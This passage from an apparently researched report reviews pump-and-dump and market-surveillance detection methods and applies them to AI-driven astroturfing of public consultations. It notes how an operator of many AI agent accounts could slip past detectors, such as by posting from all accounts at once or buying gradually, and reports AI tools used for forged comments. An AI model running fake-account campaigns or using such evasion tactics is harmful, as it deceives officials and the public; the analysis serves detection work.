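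Organisers can avoid detection if a few people buy gradually. La Morgia and colleagues describe four pumps that their detector missed, all run by one group and all with heavy buying in the hours beforehand. They argue that groups can't do this regularly, because outsiders would learn to spot the target early and members would lose trust in the organisers. Neither reason would apply to someone who controlled all the buying accounts and had no members.

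### The 86 flags without proof

The researchers also ran the 25-second detector on the remaining days of data, which covered a week on either side of each pump. It flagged 86 events that they could not match to any announcement. They believe virtually all of these were pumps by groups that were private, wrote in languages the researchers did not follow, or had deleted their messages. Their evidence is that the price charts look like those of known pumps, including a quick return to the old price.

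The detector flagged these events because they resembled known pumps, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that they were pumps, though they may well have been. If all 86 were false alarms, precision over the full two weeks would be about 76% rather than 98%.

Precision would also fall if an exchange ran the detector on all its coins. The published scores imply about five false alarms in about 950 days of trading in pumped coins. At that rate, a detector running on all 385 Binance markets that Xu and Livshits list for November 2018 would raise about two false alarms a day, whereas the 317 known pumps on Binance came about once every four days. Coins that nobody has pumped may cause fewer false alarms, but the exchange should still expect precision well below 98%.

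An earlier version of the study suggests that relying on one signal is risky. *Pump and Dumps in the Bitcoin Era* (La Morgia, Mei and colleagues, 2020) had only 104 labelled pumps and 29 flags without proof. A single threshold on rush orders had a precision of 91% on those pumps, but its precision was ten percentage points lower on the later, larger set, at about the same recall. The full classifier's precision rose from 94% to 98%.

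Exchanges could detect pumps better than outside researchers because they know the type of every order and which customer placed it. They can also act on what they find. After the exchange Bittrex warned in November 2017 that it would ban participants, its share of the pumps in the data fell from 78% to about 6%. Many groups moved to other exchanges.

### Catching the order itself

Trading data can reveal a pump only after someone has started buying. In *PumpSense*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) tried to detect the message that starts the pump. They collected 283,017 messages sent from 2017 to 2023 in 39 public Telegram groups known for organising pumps, and reviewed each one by hand. Only 2,246 (0.8%) announced the start of a pump. A second person relabelled a sample of 5,000 messages and almost always agreed with the original labels.

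The detectors process the messages in overlapping windows of 11, each containing a central message, the five before it and the five after. Mahrous and Di Pietro trained the detectors on the oldest 60% of the windows, adjusted them on the next 20% and tested them on the newest 20%. This order matches real use, where a detector has to learn from old pumps to catch new ones.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Time per window |
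|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, decision trees that use word and phrase frequencies | 71% | 88% | 9.4 millionths of a second |
| BGE-M3, a neural network that reads the text | 89% | 78% | 0.05 seconds |
| A GPT language model | 68% | 62% | 0.6 seconds |

LightGBM and BGE-M3 had almost the same AUC, at 0.91 and 0.92. Counting words works well here because organisers reuse the same phrases. The phrase "minutes left" occurred in 41% of the windows that contained a pump announcement and in 2% of the others. The language models in the study date from early 2025, so current ones might do better, but they would still be much slower than a program that counts words.

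These scores come from windows that include five later messages, which a live detector would have to wait for. Mahrous and Di Pietro also tried windows that ended at the current message. They report F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. F1 stayed between 0.79 and 0.82 for windows of seven or more messages, so waiting seems to help little, though the best result came from a window that included later messages.

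The language model GPT-4.1 identified the coin the organisers had named in 96% of 420 test cases. A program that searched for any of 12,000 coin symbols got none right, because some symbols, such as FOR and AT, are also common words. Mahrous and Di Pietro therefore propose using the fast model to screen all messages and a language model to read the 1% or so that it flags.

### Finding the organisers behind many channels

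Several channels often promote the same coin, and closing one that only repeats others' messages does little to disrupt the scheme. In *PERSEUS*, Fu, Feng and colleagues (2025) built a system to find the leading channels, which they call masterminds. It monitored 2,103 Telegram channels and extracted about 733,000 pump-related messages from 27 million.

Perseus treats messages about the same coin as one event if they recommend the same direction of trade and follow each other closely enough. It then measures two things for each pair of channels. One is how often they take part in the same events:

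overlap = events that both channels joined / events that at least one of them joined

If two channels both joined six events, and ten events involved at least one of them, their overlap is 0.6. The other measurement reflects who posted before whom. If channel *r* was in position *l*ᵣ in the order of posting and channel *s* came later, in position *l*ₛ, the strength of the link from *r* to *s* is

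h = 1 / (*l*ₛ × (*l*ₛ − *l*ᵣ))

The channel that opens an event therefore has a link of 1/(2 × 1) = 0.5 to the channel that posts next, but only 1/(5 × 4) = 0.05 to the one in fifth place. Perseus uses both measurements to build a network that shows how information probably spread. A graph neural network, a program that scores each channel partly on the channels it is linked to, then estimates how likely each one is to be a mastermind. The estimate also depends on how much prices rose after a channel's messages.

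On data from 5 to 16 February 2024, Perseus identified mastermind channels with 80% precision and 71% recall. But Fu and colleagues had themselves judged which channels were masterminds, based on who posted early, who followed and how the market reacted, which is much of the information Perseus uses. They also ruled out channels with a playful tone, vague statements or poor grammar, reasoning that masterminds are professionals. The scores therefore measure how well the system reproduces its designers' judgement. The researchers acknowledge that the true masterminds are often unknown.

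Perseus identified 438 masterminds from February to October 2024, according to the paper's abstract and results, although its introduction gives the figure as 290. Fu and colleagues offer no outside confirmation of these, such as prosecutions. Some may have been popular tipsters rather than organisers of pumps, because Perseus looks for messages that recommend buying and selling prices, which La Morgia and colleagues class as trading "signals" rather than pumps. Bitcoin had the most masterminds, with five, yet La Morgia and colleagues calculated that the buying power behind the largest pump they had monitored would raise Bitcoin's price by less than $5.

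Perseus relies on the order of posting to identify a mastermind, so it can fail when channels post simultaneously. On 14 February 2024, six channels posted an identical recommendation for a coin named STORJ in the same second, at 13:07:17. A person would see at once that the channels were connected, but Perseus failed to identify a mastermind. Fu and colleagues suggest sending simultaneous messages to a human reviewer. This failure is particularly relevant to AI agents because the operator of 50 accounts in the consultation example could post from all of them at once, or in a different order each time, and no account would appear to lead the others.

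### Pumps that trap their own members

Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues (2026), in *Pump-and-Dump meets Honeypot Tokens*, found that members of pump groups are often victims of the fraud they believe they are in on. The study covers decentralised exchanges, where people trade through programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, instead of through a company. Anyone can create a coin, or token, there and write the rules for trading it. A honeypot token has rules that let ordinary people buy it but not sell it.

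The researchers collected 3,677 operations that 83 Telegram channels had advertised as pumps between May 2021 and January 2025. In 2,629 of them, or 71.5%, the token was a honeypot. One of these, VAULT, went as follows on 11 October 2022:

- **09:32 to 09:52:** The token's creator received 50 BNB, a cryptocurrency, and sent 35 of them to four new addresses (accounts on the blockchain). The creator then launched VAULT and set its rules so that only these four addresses and the creator's own could trade it freely.
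- **13:13:** The creator began a series of 30 small purchases and sales, which made the token look active and easy to sell.
- **14:00:** The Telegram channel's administrator announced VAULT. Buyers at 33 addresses spent about $1,589 in total and received nothing.
- **14:05 to 14:21:** The four favoured addresses bought heavily and then sold everything, so the price chart looked like that of a normal pump.
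- **14:47:** The administrator advertised a rise of 2,000%. The administrator also deleted the token's address from the announcement, which made it harder for newcomers to check what had happened.
- **17:59:** The creator withdrew the remaining money, which then financed another honeypot.

To find such tokens, Cernera and colleagues wrote a program that recreates the blockchain as it was when the pump began. It buys a small amount of the token and tries to sell it immediately and after delays of up to ten minutes. It flags the token if the sale fails or if fees take more than 90% of the money. The program flagged 1,676 of 1,859 tokens (90.2%) that other researchers had labelled as honeypots, and none of 967 tokens from a list that a major exchange had reviewed. The test provides firmer evidence than a suspicious price chart because it shows directly what the token's rules allow.

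The favoured addresses also made it look as if many people were trading. Across all the honeypot operations, they made up 10.6% of the addresses that traded but accounted for 72.5% of purchases and 92.6% of sales by value. Token creators and their helpers made a profit in 99.3% of operations, for a total of $7.1 million, while 86% of the other investors lost money. In the pumps without a honeypot, 60% of people who bought before the start made a profit, and 87% of those who bought afterwards lost money.

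Cernera and colleagues found that several channels repeatedly promoted tokens from the same few creators, usually soon after the tokens appeared, but they could not prove that the channels' administrators created the tokens. They also found that money flows connected 1,661 of the honeypot operations in 70 clusters.

### Labels from organisers who did not hide

Most of the labels in these studies come from organisers who announced their plans in public. La Morgia and colleagues found groups by searching for words such as "pump" and "signal", and Cernera and colleagues began in much the same way. Mahrous and Di Pietro started from directories of pump groups and earlier research. Organisers have to advertise because they need other people's money to move the price. The operator in the consultation example controls all 50 accounts, so they have no reason to announce anything.

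A recall of 91% therefore means the detector found 91% of the announced pumps. Secret pumps may involve fewer people, who can buy more slowly because they don't have to race each other. Nobody knows how many secret pumps the detector would miss.

*Don't You Know, Pump it Up! Investigating Cryptocurrency Manipulation in Telegram-Driven Activity* (Moura, Paoletti and colleagues, 2026) tried to avoid this bias by searching channels on all subjects. The researchers analysed more than 20 million messages from 14,499 public Telegram channels, covering a year from July 2021, and found 9,799 unusual bursts of messages about a coin. Only 120 of these coincided with a jump in the coin's price or trading volume that general market movements did not explain. The researchers classified 47 of the 120 as likely pumps, because the price soon lost more than 70% of its gain or trading fell below 30% of its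 peak. They classified the other 73 as lasting market reactions.

The language of the messages around the 47 likely pumps was indistinguishable from ordinary discussion about coins. This is compatible with the PumpSense results, because PumpSense had to pick out the order to start a pump in groups that use countdowns and stock phrases, which public promotion of a coin need not contain. However, Moura and colleagues had no organisers' announcements to confirm their 47 cases. They inferred manipulation from changes in price and trading volume, which a sincere but false rumour could also have caused.

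## How market surveillance links accounts that trade together

A price chart can show that an asset's price moved unusually, but not who was buying. Stock-market regulators have fuller records than researchers who study public cryptocurrency trades. Regulators can see the orders behind a price, including cancelled ones, and trace them to customers. This lets them test directly whether a group of accounts trades together, though a positive result seldom explains why.

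### A record of every order

In the United States, the main record is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders for shares and options. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, required the exchanges to create it, and in July 2024 they reported that it was fully in place. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the database received 154 trillion events in 2024, up from 109 trillion in 2022. An event is one step in handling an order, such as when a broker receives it, sends it to an exchange, changes it or cancels it.

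Each firm that handles an order reports its own steps under its own identifier. The system links these identifiers into a chain and gives the chain a single number. Suppose a customer asks a broker for 5,000 shares. The broker sends an order for 3,000 to one exchange and 2,000 to another, then cancels the second order. Each exchange sees only the order it received, but an investigator who retrieves the chain sees all the steps in chronological order, as parts of one decision.

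Cancelled orders are important because they can reveal spoofing, in which a trader places large orders only to make demand look strong and cancels them before anyone can fill them. An older system, the electronic blue sheets, can't reveal spoofing because it covers only completed trades.

The CAT also gives each customer an identifier that works across markets, brokers and accounts, so someone who spreads purchases over four brokers appears as one customer. Since January 2026, the exchanges no longer have to store customers' names and addresses in the database, so investigators must ask the brokers to identify a customer. The blue sheets give them the customer's name, address, taxpayer number and employer, the date the account opened, and the number of the broker's employee who handles it.

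Under a separate rule, anyone who trades at least two million shares or $20 million worth in a day, including through others they control, must register with the SEC and give their registration number to every broker they use.

These identifiers link the accounts of one customer, but 50 customers who secretly follow one organiser, or 50 people who have lent the organiser their names, each have a separate identifier. Investigators have to infer the connection between them from how their accounts behave.

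On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to take direct control of the CAT and fund it with money from Congress (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same information under a new rule. Twenty-nine exchanges and associations now share responsibility for the system, and comments on the proposal are due by 25 January 2027 (Legis1, 2026, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*). The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has said that the transition would probably last until late 2027 (FTF News). The current system continues in the meantime.

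Cost is one reason for the overhaul. In 2016 the SEC expected the system to cost about $56 million a year, but the exchanges' initial budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Their budget for 2026 is about $156 million.

### Testing whether two investors trade in step

Tumminello, Lillo and colleagues (2011), in *Identification of clusters of investors from their real trading activity*, used a method called statistically validated networks to find investors who trade on the same days. Their data came from Finland's central register of shareholdings, which records changes of ownership and identifies most domestic owners individually. For each investor and each day, they calculated

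r = (shares bought − shares sold) / (shares bought + shares sold)

They classed a day as a buying day if *r* was above 0.01, a selling day if it was below −0.01, and a day of balanced buying and selling if it fell in between. Trade size doesn't affect the classification, so a household that buys 50 shares and a bank that buys 50,000 both have a buying day.

The next step is to compare two investors. Suppose there are *T* trading days, investor *i* buys on *N*ᵢ of them and investor *j* buys on *N*ⱼ. Under the null model, each investor's buying days fall at random, regardless of the other's. The probability that they share exactly *x* buying days follows the hypergeometric distribution:

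P(x) = C(*N*ᵢ, x) × C(T − *N*ᵢ, *N*ⱼ − x) / C(T, *N*ⱼ)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* days from *a*. The numerator counts the ways *j* could pick *x* of *i*'s buying days and the rest from other days. The denominator counts all the ways *j* could pick buying days. If the two investors share *X* days, the p-value is the sum of P(x) over every *x* from *X* up. The same calculation gave the chance that two independent commenters would share eight consultations.

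Suppose two investors each bought a share on 20 of the 250 trading days in a year, and eight of those days coincided. Under the null model, they would have 20 × 20 / 250 = 1.6 days in common on average. The probability of exactly eight days in common is 0.0000251, and larger overlaps add 0.0000019. The p-value is therefore about 0.000027, or one in 37,000.

### Why a striking overlap can fail the test

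An overlap that would occur by luck in one of 37,000 pairs is strong evidence if an investigator already suspected these two investors, perhaps after a tip, but much weaker if the investigator found them by searching through all investors, as with the consultation accounts. A thousand investors form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. If each investor traded independently on 20 days, 13 or 14 of those pairs would share eight or more days by luck.

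The Bonferroni correction allows for the size of the search by dividing the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With an error rate of 0.01, the threshold for each pair is

0.01 / 499,500 = 0.00000002

This keeps the chance of even one false link among all 499,500 pairs to at most 1%, provided the null model is right. Eight shared days miss the threshold by a factor of about 1,350:

| Shared buying days | p-value for one pair | Pairs expected by luck among 499,500 | Below the threshold? |
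|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 0.000027 | 13.5 | No |
| 9 or more | 0.0000019 | 0.97 | No |
| 10 or more | 0.00000011 | 0.05 | No |
| 11 or more | 0.000000004 | 0.002 | Yes |

This test would therefore miss two investors who secretly planned eight of their 20 purchases together. A pair that doesn't meet the threshold may still be connected, because the threshold is strict enough to exclude many real connections along with chance matches.

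Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) is less strict than trying to avoid every false link. It aims to keep false links to a small share of the accepted links, here 1% on average. The method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with the Bonferroni threshold, the second with twice that threshold, the third with three times it, and so on. It then finds the largest p-value that falls below its own threshold, and accepts that pair and every pair ranked before it.

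The pair with eight shared days would pass if about 1,350 pairs had p-values at least as small, because only 13 or 14 of those would be expected by chance, which is the permitted 1%. A group of 53 investors forms 1,378 pairs, so if every two of them shared eight days, the method would link them all. If few other pairs had p-values that small, two investors with the same overlap would still fail. The FDR method therefore makes large groups easier to detect but barely helps detect an isolated pair.

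The 1% guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependent ones. The tests here are not independent, because each investor belongs to 999 pairs, so it is safer to treat the 1% as approximate.

### What the Nokia study found

Tumminello and colleagues applied both methods to trading in Nokia, then the most valuable company on the Finnish stock market, from October 1998 to December 2003. Of the 164,130 investors who traded the stock, they kept the 11,385 who did so on at least 20 days. For each pair of investors, they counted only the period when both owned some Finnish security. Otherwise, two investors who had left the market in 2000 might have looked alike simply because neither traded afterwards.

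Each investor could be in one of three states on a given day, so each pair required nine tests, such as whether both bought or one bought while the other sold. The total of about 583 million tests lowered the Bonferroni threshold to about 0.00000000002. The links that passed formed a similarity network, a graph that links accounts and shows how alike their behaviour is. A standard algorithm then divided each network into clusters of closely linked investors.

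| | Bonferroni | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Investors with at least one link | 3,118 | 10,435 |
| Links | 36,664 | 330,404 |
| Clusters | 356 | 390 |
| Investors in the largest cluster | 527 | 3,000 |

Even the strict test linked 27% of the active investors to at least one other investor. In 55% of those links, the two investors matched in both buying days and selling days. Only 12 of the 36,664 links rested solely on one investor buying when the other sold. In most clusters in the strict network, a large share of the members traded on the same days.

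The looser test linked 92% of the investors who regularly traded Nokia. That many investors are unlikely to have been part of a secret agreement, so a link does not prove there was one.

Some clusters may have traded alike for more ordinary reasons, judging by their members. The largest cluster in the strict network contained more households than chance would explain. Three of the other large clusters contained unusually many government bodies and non-profit organisations, and two contained unusually many financial companies. Investors of the same type may follow similar rules and have similar needs for cash. Tumminello and colleagues suggest members of a cluster use very similar strategies, but they did not investigate why those members traded alike.

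Musciotto, Marotta and colleagues (2015), in *Patterns of trading profiles at the Nordic Stock Exchange*, ran the same test on 23 Helsinki shares for 2003 and compared it with a simpler measure of similarity. That measure is the overlap that Perseus calculates for pairs of Telegram channels, applied to trading days. The investors with eight shared buying days would score 8/32, or 0.25. Clusters based on this measure overlapped strongly with those from the statistical test, so they don't depend on a single method. However, both methods compare the same trading days, and neither shows why the investors' trading days match.

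### Why trading in step does not prove coordination

News is the most obvious innocent reason for accounts to trade together. The null model treats every trading day alike, but many investors buy on the day a company publishes its results. Tumminello and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored differences between days, which they considered small enough to neglect because the number of investors buying or selling varied by less than a factor of ten.

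Even a modest concentration of trading can make the test unreliable. Suppose 25 of the 250 days are busy because of company news, and each of the 1,000 investors makes ten of their 20 purchases on those days. Investors still choose at random among the busy days and among the quiet days, and nobody communicates. Two investors now share 10 × 10 / 25 + 10 × 10 / 225 = 4.4 buying days on average instead of 1.6. About one pair in 66, or roughly 7,500 pairs, shares eight or more days. About ten pairs share 11 or more, so the Bonferroni test links them, although it was supposed to have at most a 1% chance of producing even one false link.

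The correction accounts for the number of comparisons, but it can't fix a null model that is wrong about how independent investors behave. In this example, an investigator could get a fairer result by testing busy and quiet days separately.

Shared advisers have a similar effect. If a financial adviser recommends the same share to 40 clients one morning and they all buy it that day, 780 pairs of clients gain a shared buying day, though some of them may never have heard of each other. The employee number in the blue sheets would show whether one person at the broker handled all 40 accounts. But an adviser who is secretly paid to promote the share would leave the same trading pattern, so finding the adviser doesn't settle whether anyone broke the law.

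Unrelated accounts can also trade together because they use the same software. Customers of an automatic investment service might all buy on payday, or whenever a price falls by 5%, because they chose the same setting. Two funds that independently use the same trading program would tend to buy and sell together.

An investigator can check these explanations against other evidence. If news drove the purchases, many investors outside the cluster should have bought on the same days. If the accounts used the same trading program, their trades should follow its rule even when the rule loses money. Synchronised purchases on days with little news, by accounts that were opened in the same week and list the same address, would be harder to explain innocently.

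### From an alert to an investigation

In the European Union, the firms that handle trades do much of the work of spotting suspicious ones. Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation requires stock exchanges, brokers and other firms that arrange or carry out trades to have systems for detecting market manipulation and insider dealing (trading on confidential information). *Report On Suspicious Transaction and Order Reports (STORs)* (2025), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), describes the rule and how firms applied it in 2024. ESMA collected the figures from the 30 national regulators in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

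A broker's software might raise an alert because six customers bought the same little-traded share within ten minutes of each other on five different days. An analyst then looks for a simple explanation, such as company news or a recommendation in the broker's own newsletter. If the analyst finds one, the firm can close the alert without telling the regulator.

If the firm still has a "reasonable suspicion" that the trades could be manipulation, it must send a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR) to its national regulator without delay. The duty also covers attempted manipulation and orders that the customer changed or cancelled. If the share trades on an exchange in another country, the regulator must immediately forward the report to its counterpart there. Investigators can then look for the same pattern at other brokers. A broker normally sees only its own customers, so six accounts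 at six brokers might not trigger an alert at any of them.

ESMA's figures cover only the middle of this process:

| Stage | Number in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Alerts inside firms | Not given |
| Notifications to national regulators | 6,763 |
| STORs among these notifications | 5,981 |
| STORs forwarded to other regulators | 2,154 |
| Investigations, penalties and cases closed without action | Not given |

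Investment firms sent 76% of the notifications. The number of these firms that submitted at least one STOR fell to 659, from 738 the year before. About 57% of the notifications concerned insider dealing and 41%, or some 2,800, concerned manipulation. ESMA doesn't say how many of those involved several accounts acting together.

### What the figures reveal about false alarms

The figures aren't enough to calculate the precision of the firms' software, because ESMA doesn't report how many alerts the analysts dismissed. The 5,981 STORs are compatible with analysts finding, for example, 1% or 50% of alerts suspicious enough to report.

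The figures also do not show how many STORs concerned actual offences. A firm has to report a reasonable suspicion even without proof, so some reports will concern innocent trades even if every analyst does the job well. Data on penalties would only partly answer the question, since a regulator may drop a justified suspicion for lack of evidence.

Of the 6,763 notifications, 5,981 were STORs. The other 782 were mostly complaints, market observations and messages from people outside the reporting rules. Some of these may have been correct, so the 782 are not a count of false alarms.

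Changes in the totals are also hard to interpret. Notifications fell by 10% from 2023 to 2024, which could mean less abuse, less reporting or better filtering. In ESMA's longer series, the number of STORs fell sharply after 2018, mainly because the figures no longer included the United Kingdom, which had received 43% of that year's reports. None of these figures include manipulation that nobody noticed, so they can't measure recall.

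### A system that only proposes candidates

Researchers without access to customer records can still identify trading that deserves investigation. *AIMM-X* (Neela, 2026) describes a system that combines daily prices and trading volumes with measures of public attention, such as news coverage, web searches and social media activity. The system looks for "suspicious windows", periods when a security's returns, price swings and public attention all depart from their usual levels. It ranks these windows by a score made up of six factors, so an analyst can see how much each one contributed.

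Neela ran the system on 24 widely followed securities from 8 January to 31 December 2024. It found 233 suspicious windows, about one every five weeks for each security. Neela calls the output "triage rather than accusation", meaning that each window is a reason for a person to investigate, not a finding of manipulation.

The caution is justified because nobody had established which windows, if any, involved manipulation, so precision and recall could not be calculated. The trial also used constructed attention data in place of the live feeds a working system would use. The 233 windows therefore show that the program runs from start to finish, not that it can identify manipulators. Real news can also raise prices, volatility and attention at the same time.

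Even with better data, AIMM-X could not distinguish 50 linked accounts moving a price from 50,000 strangers doing so, because public price and volume figures don't identify the buyers. An investigator would have to ask a broker, exchange or regulator who traded during a promising window. Neela plans to compare the windows with published enforcement cases and ask experts to label examples, which would give a first indication of how many windows are worth that effort.

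## What carries over from markets to persuasion

The test that linked Nokia investors needs only a list of accounts, a list of events and a record of who took part in what. A year of public consultations provides all three, so the test works there too. Interpreting the result is harder, because consultations lack the prices, verified identities, common record and trail of profits that a stock-market regulator has.

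| In a market | In persuasion | What they have in common | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader | Account | Each acts repeatedly under one identifier | Brokers check who their customers are, but most websites don't |
| Order | Message | Each has a time and a target | An order commits money, while a message is almost free |
| Asset | Decision | The campaign targets it | People trade an asset all day, but officials usually decide once |
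| Price | Opinion | The organiser wants to move it | Exchanges publish prices continuously, while pollsters measure opinion now and then |
| Organiser's profit | Sponsor's interest | Each supplies a motive | A profitable sale leaves a record, but a sponsor may gain years later, or not in money |

Anyone who uses 50 accounts to push up a share price has to fund them all, and loses money if nobody else buys. An operator who posts 50 comments loses little if most of them are ignored. The size of an order also helps an investigator judge how far it should move the price. Comments have no comparable measure, and one from a hospital may influence an official more than a thousand from strangers. But a detector can compare the arguments in comments, while an order for 500 shares contains no argument to compare.

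Hurried buying is the best signal of a pump, but it carries over poorly to persuasion because commenters often have weeks to respond and lose nothing if somebody else comments first.

Decisions are also harder to study than assets. La Morgia and colleagues could compare hundreds of pumps because each followed the same pattern. An official decides on a draft rule once, and nobody can observe what the official would have decided without the campaign. An investigator can use all 200 consultations in the example to see which accounts act together, but has only one decision per rule from which to judge whether those accounts made a difference.

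### Opinions have no continuous price

Anyone with an exchange's trading record can see a pump move the price within seconds. Suppose a pollster tries to measure a campaign's effect by asking 1,000 people about a rule beforehand and another 1,000 afterwards, and about half support it each time. The margin of error on the change, at the usual 95% level, is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.044

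A campaign could therefore shift opinion by four percentage points without the polls reliably showing it. Reducing the margin to one point would take more than 19,000 people in each poll. Even then, the polls would measure the public's opinion, not the opinion of the official who makes the decision.

Prices also help investigators discard false leads. Moura and colleagues used market data to rule out almost 99% of the bursts of messages about coins that they had found. An investigator who found thousands of bursts of comments about draft rules would have no comparable data to filter them with.

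### Unverified owners and scattered records

A broker has to know who its customers are, and if the organiser of a scheme trades through friends, an investigator can question them. A consultation website, however, may ask only for a name and an email address, and someone operating AI agents can invent 50 of each or borrow them from real people.

The records of a persuasion campaign are also split among several organizations. An operator might post on a social network, email an official and comment on a government consultation website. The network, the email provider and the government would each hold one part of the record, and the company that hosts the AI model might hold the prompts. American exchanges took 12 years to complete their common audit trail, even though a single regulator had ordered them to build it. Social networks, email providers and governments have no shared regulator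 that could order them to build one.

### A motive without a sale

In the VAULT fraud, the trades of the four favoured addresses revealed both the method and the motive. When a company campaigns against a rule, its competitors and perhaps many of its customers also gain if the rule fails, so knowing who benefits doesn't identify the sponsor.

Investigators can sometimes trace the payment for the campaign instead. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) describes a campaign against a rule that would phase out gas water heaters around San Francisco. A software company that uses AI sent the air regulator at least 85 letters that appeared to come from concerned residents. The Bay Area Council, a business association, had paid the company. Lobbying disclosures show that the oil company Chevron, a member of the Council, gave it about $150,000 in the second quarter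 of 2026, during the campaign. The Council did not answer questions about what the money was for. Chevron's interest in the rule and its payment to the Council do not establish that it paid for the letters or knew how the software company would produce them.

Some campaigns have no financial motive. As Schroeder and colleagues note in *Science*, Russia's Internet Research Agency aimed partly to spread uncertainty and distrust, which have no market price.

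### Consultations have the fullest public record

These gaps are narrower in some settings than in others. Some governments keep a docket, a file of every submission on a draft rule, with its date and the name its author gave. A docket is much closer to an exchange's trading record than a social media feed is, since outsiders usually see only part of a feed.

*DOCKET* (2026), a dataset of American rulemaking, links 42.3 million comments to 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final ones, down to individual provisions and the agencies' replies. When agencies rewrote a provision, they adopted commenters' wording 11–26% of the time. An investigator could therefore check whether a suspicious group's wording ended up in a final rule, which is roughly the closest equivalent a consultation has to a market price. A match would still be imperfect evidence of influence, because independent commenters might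 have proposed the same words. The check would also miss campaigns to block a rule, which can succeed without getting any wording adopted.

The best-known abuse of a docket happened in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was preparing to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped American internet providers from blocking, slowing or charging extra for particular websites. The New York Attorney General investigated the comments and published the findings in 2021. According to Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake:

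- **For repeal:** more than 8.5 million came from a campaign on which a broadband industry group had spent $4.2 million, or about 49 cents per comment.
- **Against repeal:** one 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million.
- **Against repeal, origin unknown:** a further 1.6 million formed a distinct group, many with postal addresses outside the United States.

Both sides therefore had millions of fake supporters, and the fakes against repeal slightly outnumbered those for it. An official who knew only that the record contained fakes could not have told which side was responsible.

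The industry's contractors used real people's details in the fake comments. Law & Crime reports that most of these comments came from schemes that offered rewards, such as discounted children's films, for personal information. The offers appeared alongside invitations to join the campaign, but the contractors copied names they already had and claimed that those people had agreed. One comment used the name of a man who had died seven years earlier. Checking that each name belonged to a real person would have missed most of these fakes.

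Investigators proved the link to the industry with internal documents, which no docket contains. In them, the broadband group hoped to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Three contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million in total. The Attorney General did not find that the broadband companies had broken New York law, because there was no evidence that they directly knew of the fraud. Even an investigator with access to company emails may therefore be able to show who paid for a campaign but not whether they knew it was fraudulent.

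### Automated comments from 2023 to 2026

The security expert Bruce Schneier warned on Schneier on Security (2021) that the fake net-neutrality comments were discovered because they were fairly crude, and that AI would make genuine-looking comments easy to produce. A British case suggests that crude methods were still in use two years later. In October 2023 the UK government consulted the public on youth vaping, including whether to restrict disposable vapes. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that the health department classed 90,835 of the 118,756 responses, or 76%, as fraudulent.

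Counting the fake responses would have reversed the result. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports a calculation by Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, who wrote the study. With every response included, 81.3% would have opposed restrictions, but 79.6% of the valid respondents supported them. The department removed the fake responses, and the ban went ahead.

The department said that fraudulent responses did not follow the path a person takes through the form, and often came in rapid, repeated bursts from a small number of internet addresses. All but two of the 90,835 answered just three questions, and none contained free text. Nobody has identified the sender, and a simple script could have ticked the boxes. The study did not call this an AI campaign, although the Guardian did.

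The American cases involve written comments, so AI is a more plausible explanation. In June 2025 Southern California's air regulator voted 7–5 against rules that would have discouraged gas heaters. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that more than 20,000 comments against the rules came through CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered" campaigning platform. The regulator received more than 30,000 written comments in all, according to Food Manufacturing's *Southern California Air Regulators Reject Rules to Phase Out Gas Furnaces*.

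The regulator's staff contacted 172 of the supposed authors. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that five replied. Two confirmed their comments, and three knew nothing about them. The share of forgeries among the 172 could be anywhere from 2% (3/172) to 99% (170/172), depending on the 167 who did not reply. The regulator concluded that it could not judge the whole batch. Several messages from supposedly different people came from one CiviClick email address, but this confirms only that the company sent them, and it would have done the same for supporters who had agreed.

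CiviClick's chief executive denies that the company used AI in this campaign, although it sells AI tools for personalising messages. The headline "AI-Generated Comments" is therefore unproven. The effect on the vote is uncertain too. The consultant who ran the campaign said it had made "a massive difference", but he was advertising his own success. Almost 40 local governments had also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, and any of these pressures might have swayed that many.

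There is good evidence of mass forgery in consultations, and of companies with AI tools submitting comments on behalf of people who disown those comments. The evidence that language models wrote the comments is weaker.

Language models could also bias a docket without anyone organising it. *DOCKET* found that models asked how a rule should change mostly made the points that governments and industry had made, and rarely those of unions, advocates or individuals. Telling a model to play a particular kind of person did not change this. Citizens who in good faith let a chatbot choose their arguments might therefore sound like an industry campaign.

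### An organisation that logs its AI advisers

A company can come closer to market conditions than a government can, because it controls its own systems. Suppose a manager asks five AI advisers to choose a supplier, and all five recommend the same one. The company logs every adviser's instructions, sources, messages and answers. The manager can see from the log that all five based their recommendations on the same web page, which the supplier's own agent had published.

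The company can also run the event again, which no stock exchange can do. It could put the same question to an adviser 20 times with the page and 20 times without it. If the adviser chose the supplier 19 times with the page and eight times without, chance alone would produce so large a gap in that direction only about once in 4,600 such experiments. The company can therefore measure influence directly, which it could not do from a docket or a price chart.

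The experiment would not show that anyone had been dishonest, because the page might be accurate and useful. The company can also run it only if it has kept the exact model and a copy of the page as it was on the day. The log covers only the company's own systems, so it would show nothing unusual if the manager had also read five online reviews, all written by the supplier's agents.

### Investors persuaded online

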